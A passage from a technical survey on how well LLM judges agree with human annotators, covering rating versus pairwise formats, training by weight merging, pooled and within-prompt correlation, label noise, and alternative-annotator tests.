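| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.597 | 0.683 | 0.420 | 0.496 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.463 | 0.446 |
| Prometheus 2 8×7B | 0.471 | 0.526 | 0.371 | 0.412 |
| The same, further trained on GPT-4's feedback | 0.577 | 0.661 | 0.441 | 0.441 |
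| Majority vote of five judges | 0.627 | 0.715 | 0.497 | 0.529 |

Each BiGGen Bench average is the mean of nine correlations, one per area, so it is not directly comparable with FLASK's overall figure. A vote among five judges did barely better than GPT-4 Turbo alone. Combining three sampled ratings from the further trained version of Prometheus 2 raised its average from 0.577 to 0.607, slightly above the average for single ratings from the GPT-4 version whose feedback it was trained on.

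### Tests of more specific rubrics

Both teams tested whether detailed rubrics bring a judge closer to people, and their results partly conflict. Ye and colleagues compared ratings for each skill with a single overall score:

| Judge and instructions | Pearson correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, skill rubrics | 0.732 |
| GPT-4, skills without the score descriptions | 0.696 |
| GPT-4, skill rubrics but no written reasoning | 0.683 |
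| GPT-4, one overall score | 0.673 |
| GPT-4, skill rubrics but no reference answer | 0.566 |
| Claude, skill rubrics | 0.458 |
| Claude, one overall score | 0.391 |
| GPT-3.5, skill rubrics | 0.449 |
| GPT-3.5, one overall score | 0.450 |

Ye and colleagues used the overall score as the judge's score for every skill, which put it at a disadvantage. If people give an answer a 5 for conciseness and a 2 for factuality, no single number can match both. Some of the gain from 0.673 to 0.732 therefore comes from asking for more than one score. The score descriptions appear to raise the correlation by about 0.04, and the reference answer raises it by four times as much.

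In the BiGGen Bench paper, Kim and colleagues gave two judges either a general criterion, skill criteria like those in FLASK, or the prompt's own rubric. For both judges, scores based on the prompt's own rubric correlated best with human scores. The skill criteria did worse than the general one, the opposite of what Ye and colleagues had found with FLASK. Kim and colleagues suspect that the skills suit FLASK because Ye and colleagues matched them to each prompt, whereas the BiGGen prompts came first and were unrelated to the 12 skills.

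A simpler explanation is that a judge agrees most closely with people when it has the instructions they had. In FLASK, the students rated answers with the skill rubrics, so a judge with the same rubrics was answering the same question. The BiGGen annotators probably worked from each prompt's own rubric. If so, the same advantage applies there, and the two results agree.

### Why Prometheus 2 does not rank the formats

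Prometheus 2 correlated more strongly with human annotators than any other open judge that Kim and colleagues tested on FLASK in 2024. They also tested it on HHH Alignment, a set of 221 answer pairs in which people had marked the more helpful, honest or harmless answer. The last column shows how closely each judge's FLASK ratings matched GPT-4's.

| Judge (2023 and 2024) | FLASK, correlation with people | HHH Alignment, accuracy | FLASK, correlation with GPT-4 |
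|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.679 | 91.0% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 | 94.6% | 0.736 |
| Prometheus 2 8×7B | 0.555 | 85.5% | 0.659 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 74.7% | 0.617 |
| Auto-J 13B | 0.473 | 75.6% | 0.430 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.450 | 76.5% | 0.437 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.420 | 77.4% | 0.483 |

GPT-4 was well ahead of Claude 3 Opus on FLASK, but Claude was ahead on HHH Alignment. FLASK uses ratings and HHH Alignment uses comparisons, but the two also differ in almost every other way, so these results don't show that GPT-4 is better at rating and Claude at comparing. FLASK takes its prompts from academic datasets, has students score answers on 12 skills, and reports a correlation. HHH Alignment has mostly ethical and practical questions, with one preferred answer per pair, and reports a percentage.

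The judges also received a reference answer on FLASK, but not in the comparisons on HHH Alignment. Without the reference answer, GPT-4's correlation on FLASK fell from 0.679 to 0.616, and that of Prometheus 2 8×7B fell from 0.555 to 0.411.

Claude's lead on HHH Alignment is also small, at eight of the 221 pairs. The published percentages imply that five of those eight are in the "other" category, which is separate from helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

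Another experiment in the same paper separates the effect of the judge from that of the format. Kim and colleagues had the judges rate each answer in three pairwise benchmarks separately and checked whether the preferred answer got the higher score. The judges had no reference answers in either format.

| Pairs with a human preference | GPT-4, comparing | GPT-4, rating | Claude 3 Opus, comparing | Claude 3 Opus, rating |
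|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH Alignment | 91.0% | 83.7% | 94.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-bench | 79.9% | 68.0% | 77.7% | 62.7% |
| Auto-J Eval | 83.1% | 54.3% | 82.9% | 61.0% |

Claude was ahead of GPT-4 on HHH Alignment in both formats, though by only two pairs when rating. GPT-4 was ahead on MT-bench in both formats. Which judge looks better therefore depends at least as much on the material as on the format, and the FLASK result doesn't show that GPT-4 is especially good at rating.

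The experiment also compares the formats directly, and pairwise comparisons are more accurate every time, by 7 to 29 points for these two judges. But Kim and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the preferred answer gets a higher rating, so ties count as errors. If GPT-4's ratings were as accurate as its comparisons whenever the two scores differed, ties on 8% of the pairs in HHH Alignment, 15% in MT-bench and 35% in Auto-J Eval would explain the whole gap. Such rates are plausible on a five-point scale, since GPT-4o's ratings tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs even with nine possible scores.

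Prometheus 2 showed smaller gaps between the formats than GPT-4 did on all three benchmarks, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. A small gap can also mean that the judge isn't very good at comparing. On HHH Alignment, Prometheus 2 7B was right on 74.2% of pairs when rating and 74.7% when comparing, and GPT-4's ratings were more accurate than either.

### GPT-4 as a stand-in for people

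Human ratings are expensive, so many published correlations measure agreement with GPT-4 instead. On FLASK, which has both kinds of ratings, Mixtral correlated better with GPT-4 than Auto-J did (0.483 against 0.430). A developer who chose between them on that basis would have picked Mixtral, even though Auto-J correlated better with human ratings (0.473 against 0.420).

Strong judges also agreed with each other more than with people. Claude 3 Opus had a correlation of 0.736 with GPT-4 but only 0.573 with the students. Some of this difference is due to noise in the students' ratings, but judge models may also share preferences that people don't have.

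Using GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for human ratings is especially risky when the judge being tested learned from GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote the explanations in the pairwise training data for Prometheus 2. Prometheus 2 then reached a correlation of 0.898 with GPT-4 on Feedback Bench, a test set built in the same way as its training data for ratings. This figure measures how well Prometheus 2 learned to reproduce GPT-4's scores. Its correlation of 0.555 with people on FLASK is a better guide to how well it would replace human annotators.

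| Published result | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| FLASK, 200 prompts | People; some tables use GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus instead |
| FLASK, results for all 1,740 prompts | Judge models, mainly GPT-4 |
| BiGGen Bench, judges' correlations | People |
| BiGGen Bench, scores of 103 language models | Five judge models |
| Prometheus 2, ratings on Vicuna Bench and MT-bench | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus |
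| Prometheus 2, Feedback Bench and Preference Bench | GPT-4 or another commercial model |
| Prometheus 2, HHH Alignment, MT-bench votes and Auto-J Eval | People |

MT-bench appears twice because Kim and colleagues used it in two ways. For comparisons, they used votes people cast in 2023. For ratings, they used answers from four other chat models, without human scores. A judge's MT-bench correlation can therefore describe agreement with a model, while its MT-bench accuracy describes agreement with people.

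### Correlations of newer judges

Judges from 2025 and 2026 correlate with human annotators about as well as the best judges from 2024, as far as the published figures are comparable. In the 2025 experiment by Yamauchi and colleagues on BiGGen Bench, the average of five ratings from either GPT-4o or the open model Llama 3.1 70B had a slightly higher correlation than GPT-4 Turbo's single ratings (0.623).

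*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested more recent judges in November 2026, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The judges rated answers from FLASK, BiGGen Bench and three other datasets with human scores from 1 to 5. Their median Spearman correlation was 0.494. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.650 that GPT-4 reached on FLASK in 2024, because the 2026 median covers five datasets and includes two smaller judges.

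Subasic and colleagues mainly wanted to correct the judges' scores. Their best method matches the judge's distribution of scores to people's. For example, if a judge gives its lowest score to 10% of answers, those answers receive whatever scores people gave to the lowest 10%. This reduced the typical error from about 0.77 to 0.53 points and raised the share of exact matches from about 42% to 55%, which makes the scores more useful to anyone who needs to know whether an answer deserves a 4. The Spearman correlation didn't change, because this kind of correction never reverses the order of two answers.

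On BiGGen Bench, none of the 17 methods reduced the judges' errors to the level of the other datasets, even with all the available human ratings. Subasic and colleagues attribute this to the separate rubrics, since a judge may be too strict under one and too lenient under another, and a single correction can't fix both.

Few judge models have published results that compare both their ratings and their pairwise choices with human judgments of the same answers. The 2025 study of latent judges by Girrbach and colleagues covered both rating and pairwise benchmarks. Selene-1 70B, a model built for judging, did only slightly better on each than the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B. But the study derived pairwise accuracy from ratings, and some of the labels came from GPT-4 rather than people.

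### Training a judge on both formats

If ratings and comparisons depend on the same sense of quality, training a judge on one format should also help it with the other. Kim and colleagues tested this with two base models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8×7B. Their training data for ratings contained five answers to each of 20,000 prompts, one for each score from 1 to 5. To make the comparison data, they paired each answer with the other four and labeled the higher-scoring one the winner.

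In joint training, one model learned from both datasets at once. The alternative was weight merging, which starts with two copies of the base model, one trained only on ratings and one only on comparisons. Merging then combines each parameter of the two copies into a single value. In the simplest version,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{rating}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{comparing}},$$

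where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Prometheus 2 uses a variant that first discards a random part of the changes each copy made during training and scales up the rest.

| Training | 7B, rating | 7B, comparing | 8×7B, rating | 8×7B, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One format only | 0.539 | 72.6% | 0.625 | 75.4% |
| Both formats jointly | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged weights | 0.610 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

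The rating figures are average correlations with GPT-4 on three benchmarks, and the comparison figures are average accuracies against human preferences on three others. Joint training produced worse ratings than training on ratings alone and left the comparisons about the same, while merging improved both. The paper gives two values for the merged 7B judge on FLASK, 0.617 and 0.659, and the average of 0.610 uses the lower one.

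Averaging two models can help simply because their random errors partly cancel. To test whether this explained the benefit, Kim and colleagues merged two 7B judges trained on the same format with different random seeds. The merged judge did slightly worse than a single judge, so the benefit seems to come from combining the formats. For ratings, though, all of this evidence concerns agreement with GPT-4. The paper reports correlations with human ratings for different ways of merging (0.482 to 0.545 on FLASK for the 7B judge), but not for joint training.

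Not all later developers followed this recipe. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, October 2026) describes SFR-Judge, from 2025, as a single model trained jointly on comparisons, single ratings and classification. Their own work also favours joint training, at least for judges that are given only one answer at a time.

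Zangooei and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B to decide whether an answer meets a criterion, such as being free of hallucinations. For each labelled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a second answer to the same prompt, meant to get the opposite label with as few changes as possible. DeepSeek-R1 checked each pair in both orders. The researchers then trained the models to predict the original labels and to pick which answer in each pair meets the criterion.

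| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average score on six criteria |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Merged weights | 86.6 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Single answers and pairs jointly | 90.4 |

The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to answers that meet the criterion and answers that don't. Pairs alone hardly helped, probably because they show which answer is better but not where the line between pass and fail is. Adding them to single answers raised the score by 2.5 points. Joint training beat merging on all six criteria.

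Zangooei and colleagues explain the difference with the shape of each format's training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Suppose a parameter has the best value $\theta_r$ for rating and $\theta_p$ for comparing, and that $c_r$ and $c_p$ measure how steeply each loss rises away from its best value. If a share $w$ of the training data consists of ratings, joint training settles at

$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \frac{w\,c_r\theta_r + (1-w)\,c_p\theta_p}{w\,c_r + (1-w)\,c_p}.$$

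With $\theta_r = 0$, $\theta_p = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, joint training puts the parameter at 0.2 if it matters four times as much for rating as for comparing, and at 0.8 if it matters four times as much for comparing as for rating. Merging with equal weights puts it at 0.5 in both cases, so it changes parameters that are important for rating even when they matter little for comparing.

The formula alone doesn't explain why Kim and colleagues found the opposite. They built the pairs for Prometheus 2 from the same prompts and answers as the ratings, although Zangooei and colleagues suggest that the two came from separate collections, which would favour merging because the two copies would then make unrelated errors. A more likely reason is that the two answers in a Prometheus 2 pair could differ in many ways at once, while those in the pairs from 2026 differ mainly in the criterion. The tasks were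 also very different, since Prometheus 2 had to apply a thousand criteria on a five-point scale, whereas Zangooei and colleagues trained a separate judge for each yes-or-no criterion.

The 2.5-point gain may not be due to the pairwise format alone. Joint training also gave the judge thousands of new answers, and none of the five conditions used those answers as additional single-rating examples.

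## What a correlation with human ratings leaves out

A judge's ratings can correlate highly with human ratings even if the judge prefers the wrong answer to every prompt. Suppose people rate two answers to one prompt 1 and 2, and the judge rates them 2 and 1. On a second prompt, people rate the answers 4 and 5, and the judge rates them 5 and 4. The Pearson correlation across the four answers is 0.8, but a developer who relied on this judge would choose the worse answer to both prompts.

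### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The 0.8 is a pooled correlation, which treats all the answers as one list. It is high because the judge correctly gives higher scores to the prompt with the better answers. To calculate a within-prompt correlation, researchers first subtract each prompt's average from its scores. In the example, this leaves -0.5 and 0.5 for people and 0.5 and -0.5 for the judge on both prompts, so the correlation is -1.

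If every prompt has the same number of answers, the pooled correlation is a mixture of the two kinds of agreement:

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{B_h B_j}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-B_h)(1-B_j)}\; r_{\text{within}}.$$

$B_h$ and $B_j$ are the shares of the variance in the human and judge scores that come from differences between prompts, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the prompts' average human and judge scores. Both shares are 0.9 in the example, so the overall correlation is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$.

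Pairwise accuracy usually avoids this problem because researchers pair answers to the same prompt. In the example, pairwise accuracy is 0%. It would be 67% if researchers derived preferences from all six possible pairs, including pairs of answers to different prompts.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers sometimes generate several answers to a prompt and let a judge choose which one the user sees. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, March 2026) tests how well a pooled correlation predicts a judge's success at this task. GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The reference scores came with an existing dataset, and the paper doesn't make clear whether people or a model assigned them, so the experiment is better evidence about pooling than about GPT-5's agreement with people.

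The pooled correlation was 0.47, and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's. By the formula above, agreement within prompts contributed only 0.06 to the pooled correlation. With the same variances, a judge that ordered the answers to each prompt at random would have reached about 0.41, and a judge with a perfect within-prompt correlation only about 0.63.

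GPT-5 also used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and it gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs from the same prompt. Its top-rated answer, with ties broken at random, was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a random pick. Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves, which was 21% for GPT-5.

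Five other judges rated answers to 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, but ranking the judges by pooled correlation gave the same order as ranking them by recovery. Pooled correlation is therefore more reliable for comparing judges than for measuring how good each one is.

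Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and accuracy with ties counted as half right rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. On pairs where the ratings tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Much of the information missing from its ratings was thus available when it compared the answers. The results for choosing among four answers were different:

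| Judge and task | Recovery, rating | Recovery, comparing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, best of two, 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, best of four, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5, best of four, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The first row exaggerates the recovery for both formats because it includes 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad. The samples behind the other two rows are too small to show that ratings were better. The estimate from 5,000 prompts has a margin of error of about 2 points. If prompts vary as much in the smaller samples, the margin is about 16 points for 100 prompts and about 25 for 40. In another test, GPT-5 made only some of the six possible comparisons per prompt, and recovery on 3,741 prompts rose from 20.7% with ratings to 51.3% with comparisons. The larger samples favour comparisons, but Landesberg treats this last result as exploratory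 because almost no prompt had all six comparisons.

### Restricted range and easy pairs

A correlation depends on how much the answers differ in quality as well as on the judge. Suppose the judge's scores rise in a straight line with people's, with the same scatter everywhere. If the standard deviation of the human scores changes by a factor of $u$, the correlation changes from $r$ to

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}.$$

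A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on answers from weak and strong chat models would have a correlation of only 0.55 on a set with half the spread, such as answers from strong models alone, even though it is equally precise on both sets.

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) gives an extreme example from another task, deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing. Overall, three judges' scores had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with human scores. Among the true matches, which people scored 9.8 on average, the correlations were only 0.23 to 0.41 when the prompt revealed the correct label. The human scores in this group had almost no differences for the judges to reproduce.

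Researchers can also widen the range of scores on purpose. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports human ratings of 300 samples chosen to cover low, middle and high judge scores. This makes sensible use of a small budget for human ratings, but it raises the correlation, and the paper warns against applying the figures to the full set of samples.

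Pairwise accuracy has the same weakness, because pairs with a large gap in quality are easy to judge. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and accuracy without ties rose from 67.6% to 88.2%. GPT-5 was right on 98.2% of the pairs that included a bad answer. These percentages imply that such pairs made up about two thirds of the pairs counted, although they are only four of the ten possible pairs among five answers. Their share was this high because most of the harder pairs were ties and were excluded.

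### Noise in the human labels

Human ratings contain random error, which lowers any judge's correlation with them. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of its variance that is not random error. If $R_h$ and $R_j$ are the reliabilities of the human and judge scores and their errors are independent, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_j}.$$

Under the attenuation formula, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ with human labels of reliability 0.6. If the averages of the three FLASK annotators had this reliability, GPT-4's published correlation of 0.68 would correspond to 0.88 with error-free labels. This correction is wrong if people and the judge share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, because the formula counts the shared bias as true agreement.

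The cap on a judge's correlation with average human ratings can be higher than the correlation between the people themselves. Suppose three people rate the same answers, and the correlation between any two of them is 0.4. Each person's ratings then correlate at 0.48 with the average of the other two. The average of all three has a reliability of 0.67, so a perfect judge could reach a correlation of 0.82 with it.

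*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) uses the average correlation between pairs of raters as the practical ceiling for a judge, on the grounds that a judge can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. But the paper compares the judge with the average of three raters, which is less noisy than any one of them, so a good judge can exceed that ceiling. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating separately how well a typical rater matches the others and how reliable the average rating is.

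The difference can be large when many people rate each item. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used recordings of English learners that about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency. One rater's scores had a typical rank correlation of 0.62 with the group's average, while the cap for a perfect scorer was 0.99. Uehara's automatic scorer reached 0.82, so it agreed with the group better than most individual raters did but was still well below the cap.

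Noisy labels can also make a judge look as good as people when it isn't. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) grouped items by how much people agreed on them. In one test, five people and Claude 3 Sonnet decided whether one sentence followed from another. The table shows agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), first among the five people and then between their majority label and the judge's.

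| Items | Share of items | Among people | Judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less agreement | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Overall, the judge seems to agree with people slightly more than people agree with each other, but on the clearest items it agrees with them much less than they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create the illusion that a judge approximates the human majority. They found the same pattern in preference votes from MT-bench, so the problem also affects pairwise comparisons.

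Part of the gap on the clear items comes from how Elangovan and colleagues selected them. All five people had to agree on an item for it to count as clear, so their agreement there is 1.00 by definition, but a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed. If each person independently picks the obvious label 90% of the time, all five agree on 59% of items, close to the 58% in the table, and a sixth person matches them on 90% of those. The judge matched them on 89%. Some items are easier than others, so a real sixth person would probably match the five on more than 90% of the clear items, but the judge's shortfall is still likely to be smaller than the table suggests.

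Label noise affects pairwise accuracy in much the same way. If a judge picks the truly better answer with probability $a$ and a human vote is right with probability $p$, independently of each other, they agree with probability

$$a\,p + (1-a)(1-p).$$

If the human votes are right 80% of the time, a perfect judge scores 80% accuracy against them, and a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 74%. A real difference of 10 points shrinks to 6. Pairwise accuracy also includes agreement by chance. For the 21 judges in the experiment by Norman and colleagues, correcting for chance lowered agreement on MT-bench by 33 to 41 points.

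These formulas treat all disagreement between people as error. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that the criteria for many items allow more than one reasonable interpretation. If a 3 and a 5 are both defensible ratings, their average of 4 may not match anyone's opinion, and collecting more ratings won't reveal a single correct score.

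### Consistent scores and constant offsets

Like LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B gave consistent but inaccurate scores in Tiwari's tests. It gave the same score all three times for 92.3% of answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ratings. Noise in the human ratings can't explain these low correlations, because the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967 and the reliability of the nine annotators' average was 0.996.

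Qwen also scored answers 9.5 points too high on average. Subtracting 9.5 points from every score would correct this but leave the correlation at 0.34.

*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) used a judge to check individual facts in meeting summaries. When two annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge was too lenient in about nine cases out of ten. The paper treats the absolute scores as upper bounds but considers comparisons between systems unaffected, because the same judge scored every system. However, the same judge can be more lenient toward some systems than others.

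A judge that makes errors at the same rate for all systems still ranks them in the right order, but it gets the size of the differences wrong. Suppose 10% of one system's facts are wrong and 30% of another's, and the judge accepts a fifth of the wrong facts. It then reports error rates of 8% and 24%, a difference of 16 percentage points instead of 20.

People can correct an average score by labelling a random sample of the answers. The corrected estimate is the judge's average over all answers plus the average difference between the human and judge scores in the sample. Here the correlation is useful, because it determines how much human work the judge saves. If people label $n$ of $N$ answers, the precision is roughly that of

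$$\frac{n}{1 - r^2(1 - n/N)}$$

human labels without a judge. With 50 labels on 1,000 answers, a correlation of 0.45 makes them worth about 62, and a correlation of 0.7 about 94. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge for this purpose if $r^2$ is below 0.2, which is a correlation of about 0.45. Neither of Tiwari's judges reaches that level.

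More complex corrections can raise a correlation without improving any choice. Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores with a curve that never reversed their order. This raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery fell slightly, by 0.3 points.

### Two judges on the same answers

Correlations from a few hundred answers are imprecise. Tiwari's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.145 to 0.405 for LLaMA and from 0.178 to 0.491 for Qwen. It is tempting to conclude from the overlap that the judges are equally good, but overlapping intervals don't settle the question. Both judges rated the same answers, so an unusual sample tends to raise or lower both correlations together, and their difference varies less than two separate intervals suggest:

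$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2\,c\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}.$$

Here SE is the standard error and $c$ is the correlation between the sampling errors of the two estimates. Tiwari's intervals imply standard errors of about 0.066 and 0.080. The difference of 0.065 between the judges would be statistically significant only if $c$ were above about 0.9, so this experiment is weak evidence that Qwen is better.

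Researchers who use a paired bootstrap don't need to estimate $c$. They draw a random sample of the answers with replacement, calculate both judges' correlations on it, record the difference, and repeat this thousands of times. Uehara used this method to test whether adding a language model's judgement improved a scorer based on speech timing. The correlation rose by 0.054 on 130 recordings, with an interval from 0.017 to 0.108. If the two correlations had come from separate sets of 130 recordings, the standard error of their difference would have been nearly as large as the improvement.

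Answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole prompts, as Landesberg did. Tiwari resampled individual answers even though each question had three, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the intervals indicate. The same applies to pairwise accuracy when two judges compare the same pairs or when several pairs share a prompt.

### Modelled gaps between people and judges

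Two judges can have the same correlation with people even if one makes random errors and the other marks down every long answer. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a model called Bridge to tell such cases apart. It assumes that people's opinion of an answer depends on a hidden score $Z_h$, and that the judge's hidden score is

$$Z_j = \beta Z_h + \gamma_1 X_1 + \gamma_2 X_2 + \dots,$$

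where each $X$ is a measurable feature such as length. A negative $\gamma$ for length means that the judge gives a longer answer a lower score than a shorter one that people like equally well. For comparisons, the features are differences between the two answers, so the same model covers both formats.

To fit the model, Maia Polo and colleagues first calculated $Z_j$ from the judge's probabilities for each score or verdict, then looked for the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that best predicted the human labels. They did this for six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Prometheus 2, using about 2,800 rated answers from BiGGen Bench and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

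In both datasets, all six judges gave less credit for length than people did. The coefficients for length ranged from -0.39 to -0.83 on BiGGen Bench and from -0.54 to -2.05 on Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave less credit than people for creative and engaging answers and more credit for bold text. A coefficient further from zero doesn't always mean a larger gap between a judge and people, because its size also depends on how extreme the judge's probabilities are.

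The result for length is surprising, since many developers correct judges for favouring long answers. A judge can favour long answers and still do so less than people do. In that case, removing its preference for length would reduce its agreement with people, though this may still be the right decision if people overvalue length. Bridge measures the gap between people and a judge but does not determine which of them is right.

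These are associations rather than effects, because nobody changed the answers' length while keeping the rest the same. The gaps may also depend on the prompts. When Maia Polo and colleagues looked only at technical questions from Chatbot Arena, none of the gaps was statistically significant, though the sample was smaller.

After training on small sets of human labels, the model made judges' probabilities more accurate even without any features, with the clearest gains on BiGGen Bench. The length gap appeared with both ratings and comparisons, so neither format removes it. But the two datasets had different prompts and annotators, so the experiment can't show which format has the larger gap.

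### The alternative annotator test

A developer who wants to replace human annotators needs to know whether the judge is as good as another person would be. No fixed correlation can answer this, because people agree much more on some tasks than on others. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed comparing the judge with each annotator in turn:

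1. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person's labels aside and measures, item by item, how closely that person and the judge each match the remaining people. For votes, this is the share of people who gave the same verdict. For ratings, it is the root of the mean squared difference.
3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, $\rho_f$, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge does, $\rho_h$. Ties count towards both.
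4. A t-test checks whether $\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the higher cost of human labels and is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the judge is closer to the other annotators on 25 of 100 items, the annotator is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. Then $\rho_f$ is 0.70 and $\rho_h$ is 0.75. The judge wins with the allowance for experts ($p \approx 0.02$ before correction), although it matched the others slightly less well than the annotator did, but it doesn't win with the allowance for crowdworkers. The allowance is larger for experts because their labels cost the most.

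Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. With basic prompts, none of the models passed on MT-bench or SummEval. On 77% of MT-bench items, GPT-4o matched the other annotators at least as well as the one set aside did, but it didn't win against any of the three annotators. The failure may be due to a lack of data. Each item had only about two annotators on average, so setting one aside often left a single vote to compare with.

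On SummEval, the test and the correlation ranked the judges in nearly opposite orders:

| Judge (2024), SummEval | Pearson correlation | Average $\rho_f$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.62 |

Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced labels. If people give most summaries a 5, a judge that gives every summary a 5 will be close to them on most items, even though its scores don't separate good summaries from bad ones. A judge that orders the summaries well but scores them all too low can correlate well with people's ratings without being close to them. In tests on samples of 100 items, adding four worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's correlation from 0.49 to 0.60 and the average share of annotators it beat from 0 to 77%.

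The test favours judges that stay close to the consensus. Calderon and colleagues proved that the ideal judge under this test gives the average rating, or the majority label when the task is to choose between labels. If two people rate an answer 3 and 5, a judge that gives it a 4 is closer to them than a third person who gives it a 5. A judge that passes may therefore represent the typical annotator well but a minority badly.

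### Annotators who share few items

The alternative annotator test needs people who have labelled many of the same items, which is rare in large collections of votes. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people judged ten pairs each, too few to test each person separately, so the researchers had to use the average of $\rho_f$ instead. That average is informative but doesn't give a pass or a fail.

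Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, solved this problem in November 2026 with a test that ignores who gave each label. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one of them at random with the judge's and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. Repeating this on random samples of the items shows how uncertain the change is. The judge passes if the researcher can be 95% confident that

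$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}} > \alpha_{\text{human}} - 0.1\,(1 - \alpha_{\text{human}}).$$

On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chat model answers, alpha among people was 0.28, so the lowest acceptable alpha after replacing one label in three with a model's label is about 0.21. Alpha rose to 0.33 with labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell to 0.12 with labels from Llama 3.1 8B.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset when they reasoned before answering, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. One dataset had known correct labels, which allowed a check of the test. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None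 of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

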